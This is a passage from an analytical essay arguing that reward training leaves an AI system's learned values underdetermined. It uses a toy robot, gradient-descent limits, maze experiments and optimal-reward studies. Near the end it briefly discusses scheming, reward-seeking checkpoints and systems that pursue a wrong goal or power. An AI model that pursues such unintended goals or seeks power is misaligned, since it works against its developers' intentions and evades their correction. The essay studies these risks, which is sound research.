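So a high reward in training does not by itself secure the intended goal.

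This version of the argument doesn't require imperfect feedback. In the maze where every door was red, the reward was exactly right and the ambiguity remained. Imperfect feedback makes the problem worse, because acting on the intended value may then earn less reward than acting on a rival value. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes this point about flawed reward signals, but adds that they don't rule out the intended motivations, since training rarely pushes a system all the way to the behaviour that earns the most reward.

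The argument also does not assume that a trained system optimizes its reward. That assumption is still common in formal work such as *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026).

### Many values, one reward

The robot with two weights, one for trash and one for blue walls, shows how far the first premise can go. In the training room, where x = (1, 2), any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 make it grab with probability σ(5), or about 0.99. Three of the infinitely many possibilities are:

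| Weights (trash, blue wall) | Trash and blue wall, as in training | Trash in a white room | Blue wall, no trash |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| (1, 2) | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| (−1, 3) | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.998 |

All three robots earn the same reward in training. The first responds only to trash, so at a bare wall it has no reason to grab or to hold back. Trash makes the third less likely to grab.

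Perfect learning would not remove this kind of ambiguity. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an agent that has a known goal, always chooses what it believes is best, and has correctly learned the effects of its choices in training. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between treatment A, which succeeds for 40 per cent of patients, and treatment B, which succeeds for 60 per cent. The AI then treats patients who also take a second drug, which improves their blood pressure.

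Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on everything in the training data. Under one, with blood pressure fixed at the good level, treatment B succeeds for 80 per cent of patients and treatment A for 20. Under the other, A succeeds for 80 per cent and B for 40. Someone who has watched the AI only in training can't tell which model it has learned, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

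They also work out when an observer can rule a choice out. In this example, we could be sure that the AI would not choose A only if

P_B(good blood pressure, success) + P_A(good blood pressure, failure) > 1

where P_A and P_B are the proportions of training patients when the AI gives treatment A or B. The sum here is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Neither term can be larger than the share of patients with good blood pressure, so more than half of the training patients would need to have it. In general, the more often the new condition already occurred in training, the better the chance of ruling something out. The first premise is therefore strongest for narrow training and weakens as training covers more of what the system will meet later.

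### Training the robot for longer

Suppose the two-weight robot starts with both weights at zero, and trash and blue walls always occur together. Each button press adds 0.1 · (1 − p) · (1, 2) to the weights, where p is the probability of grabbing. As the robot becomes more reliable, 1 − p shrinks and so do the changes, but they always point in the same direction, so the weights stay in the ratio 1 to 2 however long training runs. The table gives the average number of trials needed to reach each pair of weights.

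| Trials | Weights | Trash and blue wall | Trash in a white room | Blue wall, no trash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 300 | (1, 2) | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| About 44,000 | (2, 4) | Over 0.9999 | 0.88 | Over 0.999 |
| About 6.5 million | (3, 6) | Over 0.9999 | 0.95 | Over 0.9999 |

Longer training improves the robot's response to trash in white rooms, but it also makes the robot almost certain to grab at bare walls. The robot responds more consistently to everything that resembles the training room, yet it never learns which feature the person was pressing the button for, because no trial has one feature without the other.

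*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves a more general result for logistic regression, which calculates probabilities with the same formula. If some set of weights can classify every training example correctly, gradient descent keeps increasing the weights indefinitely, while the ratio between them approaches a fixed limit extremely slowly. At that limit, the boundary between the two classes is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The limit depends on the examples, and nothing in the calculation refers to what anyone wanted the classifier to learn.

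The starting weights matter too. A second robot might begin at (5, 0) because earlier training taught it to recognize trash. After 300 trials in the same room, its weights are about (5.1, 0.3), and it grabs at a bare blue wall with probability 0.64, compared with 0.98 for the first robot. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) notes that the limiting ratio doesn't depend on the starting point, so with endless training the second robot's weights would also approach a ratio of 1 to 2. But it would need about 44,000 trials to become as likely to grab at a bare wall as the first robot was after 300. Two learners with the same limiting ratio can therefore differ for as long as anyone is likely to train them.

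The order of experience has a similar effect. Suppose the person starts giving a reward of −1 whenever the robot grabs at a bare wall. Right after the first button press, each encounter with a bare wall would lower the weight on blue walls by about 0.05 on average. At (1, 2) each encounter would lower that weight by only 0.0035, and at (2, 4) by 0.00007. Corrections shrink with 1 − p, as the effects of button presses do.

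Even the update rule affects which weights the robot learns. Developers often use the Adam optimizer, which rescales the change to each weight. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) cites a proof that Adam tends towards a different limit from ordinary gradient descent. For this robot, Adam's limit would be equal weights. If both weights were 1.67, the robot would still grab with probability 0.99 in training, and it would grab at trash in a white room with probability 0.84, compared with 0.73 for the first robot.

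An example this small can't show how often real systems go wrong. The 1 to 2 ratio is an assumption about the picture, and the robot's features are fixed, whereas a large network may already have a good concept of trash from pretraining. Soudry and colleagues extend their theorem to deep networks only in a restricted setting. The example does show that further training on the same cases won't necessarily correct a mistake that those cases never expose, and this doesn't depend on the particular numbers.

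### What the learner's limits contribute

The ambiguity comes from limited experience, and unlimited computing power wouldn't remove it. An ideal reasoner might start out thinking it equally likely that the person wants it to grab trash and that she wants it to grab at blue walls. Every training trial is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the odds would still be equal after a million trials.

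However, the ideal reasoner wouldn't behave like the robot. It knows that the question is open, and at a bare blue wall it can ask. Suppose that grabbing is worth 1 if the person wants it and −1 if she doesn't, that doing nothing is worth 0, and that a question costs 0.1. Grabbing without asking is worth 0 on average. Asking first is worth

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.4

because the reasoner will grab only if she says yes. So it asks, and the ambiguity does little harm.

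This exception to the argument is real but narrow. The reasoner already aims at what the person wants and treats the button presses as evidence about it. Reward training doesn't automatically produce that aim, so somebody would have to build it in or find a way to train it. The reasoner must also notice that the bare wall is a new kind of situation, and the right hypothesis must be among those it considers. Researchers have begun to study agents that detect unfamiliar situations and accept a penalty to ask an expert. Such agents are as bounded as any other machine, so the exception doesn't require unlimited computation. The ideal reasoner is protected because it keeps more than one hypothesis open.

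Limited optimization adds a separate problem, even when the training cases do distinguish between two goals. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study a mouse that earns reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which is usually in the top left corner of a maze. A mouse that always heads for the corner would fail only in the mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. Let α be the proportion of such mazes in training, and let ε be how far below the best possible average reward a policy can be when training stops. If the reward in any maze is at most 1, heading for the corner costs at most α on average. Their first theorem says that if

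α ≤ ε

then some policy that training could accept pursues the corner at the expense of the cheese. For example, if the cheese is elsewhere in 1 per cent of mazes, and training stops within 2 per cent of the best score, a corner-seeking mouse can pass.

The theorem shows only that training could produce such a mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether it does by training agents in three simple environments. In two of them, agents kept pursuing the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of training levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third, about 1 per cent was enough, and substantially longer training helped slightly. More optimization can help here because some levels penalize the wrong goal.

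They also tested a remedy, in which a second program searches for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score and trains it on those. If both programs work perfectly, the agent can't end up far from the best score in any available level. In practice, the strongest version worked in all three environments whenever any distinguishing levels were present, though it relied on an exact calculation of the best score. Weaker versions failed when those levels were too rare. The method also needs a way to generate the right situations and a reward that is reliable in them. The person with the button would have to think of showing the robot a bare blue wall, or have a program that generates that situation.

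"Bounded" now refers to at least three different limits. The learner's experience fits rival values equally well, the training process may stop before it corrects a rare mistake, and the designer can't foresee every situation worth including. The network's capacity, which was emphasised in the original argument, matters mainly because it affects which of the rival values is easiest to learn.

### Rewards that suit a limited learner

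A line of research on "optimal rewards" seems at first to rescue the original argument, because it found that limited agents often do better with a goal that differs from their designer's. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separate the reward an agent learns from and the fitness by which an outsider judges its life. The optimal reward is

r* = argmax_r E[F(h)]

where h is the agent's history when it learns from reward function r in a randomly chosen environment, and F(h) is the fitness of that history.

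In one experiment, Singh and colleagues simulated an animal on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The animal gained a unit of fitness for every step it was not hungry. Drinking added no fitness, but eating failed whenever the animal was thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions. The best one gave −0.05 when the animal was both hungry and thirsty, and −0.01 when it was only hungry, so it penalized thirst even though fitness did not. Every reward function that outperformed the best purely fitness-based one included such a penalty. If the penalty was too large, the animal spent so much time avoiding thirst that it ate too little.

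Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, connected this to the agent's limits. They simulated a bird looking for worms in three dead-end corridors. In one version, the bird couldn't see a worm until it was on the same square and couldn't remember where it had already looked. The designer wanted it to eat as many worms as possible. The alternative reward gave some weight to eating, but much more to actions the bird hadn't taken recently in that place, which kept it searching.

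| Bird | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 6.0 |
| Limited bird, rewarded only for eating | Less than 0.01 |
| Limited bird, best alternative reward | 74.5 |
| Bird that keeps track of where the worm could be | 115.3 |

The limited bird did far worse than one that moved at random when its reward was the designer's objective. In another version, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The alternative reward helped at intermediate depths but stopped helping once the bird could plan eight steps, which was enough to reach any worm. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the same is true of other limits, and that an unbounded agent would therefore not need a goal different from its designer's.

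This work supports Turner's point that a good reward need not specify what the designer wants, but it gives less support to the original argument. A learner's limits can make a goal that differs from the designer's more useful. In these experiments, however, the researchers searched for such a goal because it served the designer better, so the difference was an advantage.

The experiments also provide no evidence about what reward training leads a system to value. The birds are designed to plan for whatever reward the researchers give them, so maximizing reward is already their goal. The results could still matter in new conditions. If the simulated animal moved to a place where thirst did not prevent eating, a fixed penalty for thirst would keep sending it to the water for no benefit. That would be an instance of the third premise in which someone had deliberately chosen the reward well.

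### What no longer follows

The original argument suggested that a more capable learner would come closer to pursuing reward. If learned values are imperfect copies of reward because the learner is limited, then loosening those limits should improve the copy. The rebuilt argument gives no reason to expect this. Some systems do move towards reward, as the later o3 checkpoint did, but the explanation has to come from their training, because greater capability alone is not enough.

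Distance from reward also no longer measures error. For example, the robot that left letters alone missed 20 of 1,000 presses, but it was the one its owner wanted.

The argument also no longer works as a single law covering evolution, people and AI. Its conclusion is about what a designer intended, and neither natural selection nor the brain's reward system has intentions. All three cases still show that things that once occurred together can stop doing so. But we can't count contraception as a case of a learner missing its designer's goal, so we can't use it to estimate how often AI systems will miss their developers' goals.

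The three steps of the rebuilt argument survive, with limits on each. The first holds wherever training separates two features too rarely or not at all. The third depends on where people use the system, since two values that differ only in rooms the robot never enters will never cause trouble. Any training of this kind can therefore leave a gap between what the system learned and what the designer intended. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given system has such a gap and how large it is.

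### Is this enough to worry about?

A critic could say that the rebuilt argument is too weak to be interesting. It does show only that a system might acquire the wrong values, not that it will, and certainly not that those values would be harmful. Some familiar conclusions therefore need more support than they usually get.

Even if most possible values were bad, it would not follow that training would probably produce a bad one. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* mentions the argument that scheming is likely because a huge number of different long-term goals would each lead a system to perform well in training. A commenter on the paper objected that such counting is invalid unless it reflects which goals a neural network tends to learn. In the two-weight robot example, infinitely many pairs of weights would earn the same reward, but training from zero leads to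 one particular pair, which we can calculate.

The outcome could be benign for several reasons. Developers may use pretraining text and written instructions to make the intended goal so prominent that it is the easiest one to learn. A collection of narrow drives might produce much the same behaviour after release as in training. Developers also don't rely on reward alone, since they test models before releasing them and change the training if they dislike the results.

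The rebuilt argument supports a conclusion of serious harm only with further premises, which it doesn't itself establish. One might be that the system has acquired a long-term goal, since power is useful for almost any such goal. Another is that the system is highly capable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite a warning that better capabilities could make outcomes worse if they serve the wrong goal. Unlike an agent that gets stuck in a new maze and achieves nothing, one that skilfully pursues the wrong goal changes the world in ways nobody wanted.

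The bounded-learner argument still has practical consequences. Because of it, developers deciding whether to release a system can't infer from a high training score that the system has the goal they intended. The argument also suggests where to look for problems. Developers can list what always accompanied success in training, such as blue walls, a coin at the end of the level or a grader's approval, then separate those things and watch what the system does. With the two-weight robot, this would reveal the problem after a few bare walls.

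Optimists sometimes draw the opposite conclusion from Turner's work. If reward was never a target, a trained system has not missed one, and the problem of proxies seems to disappear. Some of Turner's remarks encourage this reading. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, he argues that researchers have repeatedly failed to write down an objective that would be safe to maximize, even for simple tasks such as making diamonds. These failures are usually thought to suggest that alignment is hard, but Turner disagrees because he thinks nobody needs such an objective to shape a system's values.

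That inference is more careful than the optimist's. It removes one reason for pessimism, and Turner says the failures don't help us tell whether shaping values is hard or easy. *Reward is not the optimization target* leaves open the central question of how to grow "good cognition" inside a trained system. To answer it, we need to know which values a given course of training will produce, and by the second premise we can't learn that from reward alone.

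The rebuilt argument does not use the word "proxy", so giving up the word cannot refute the argument. Without the word, the person with the button would still have a robot that grabs at blue walls.
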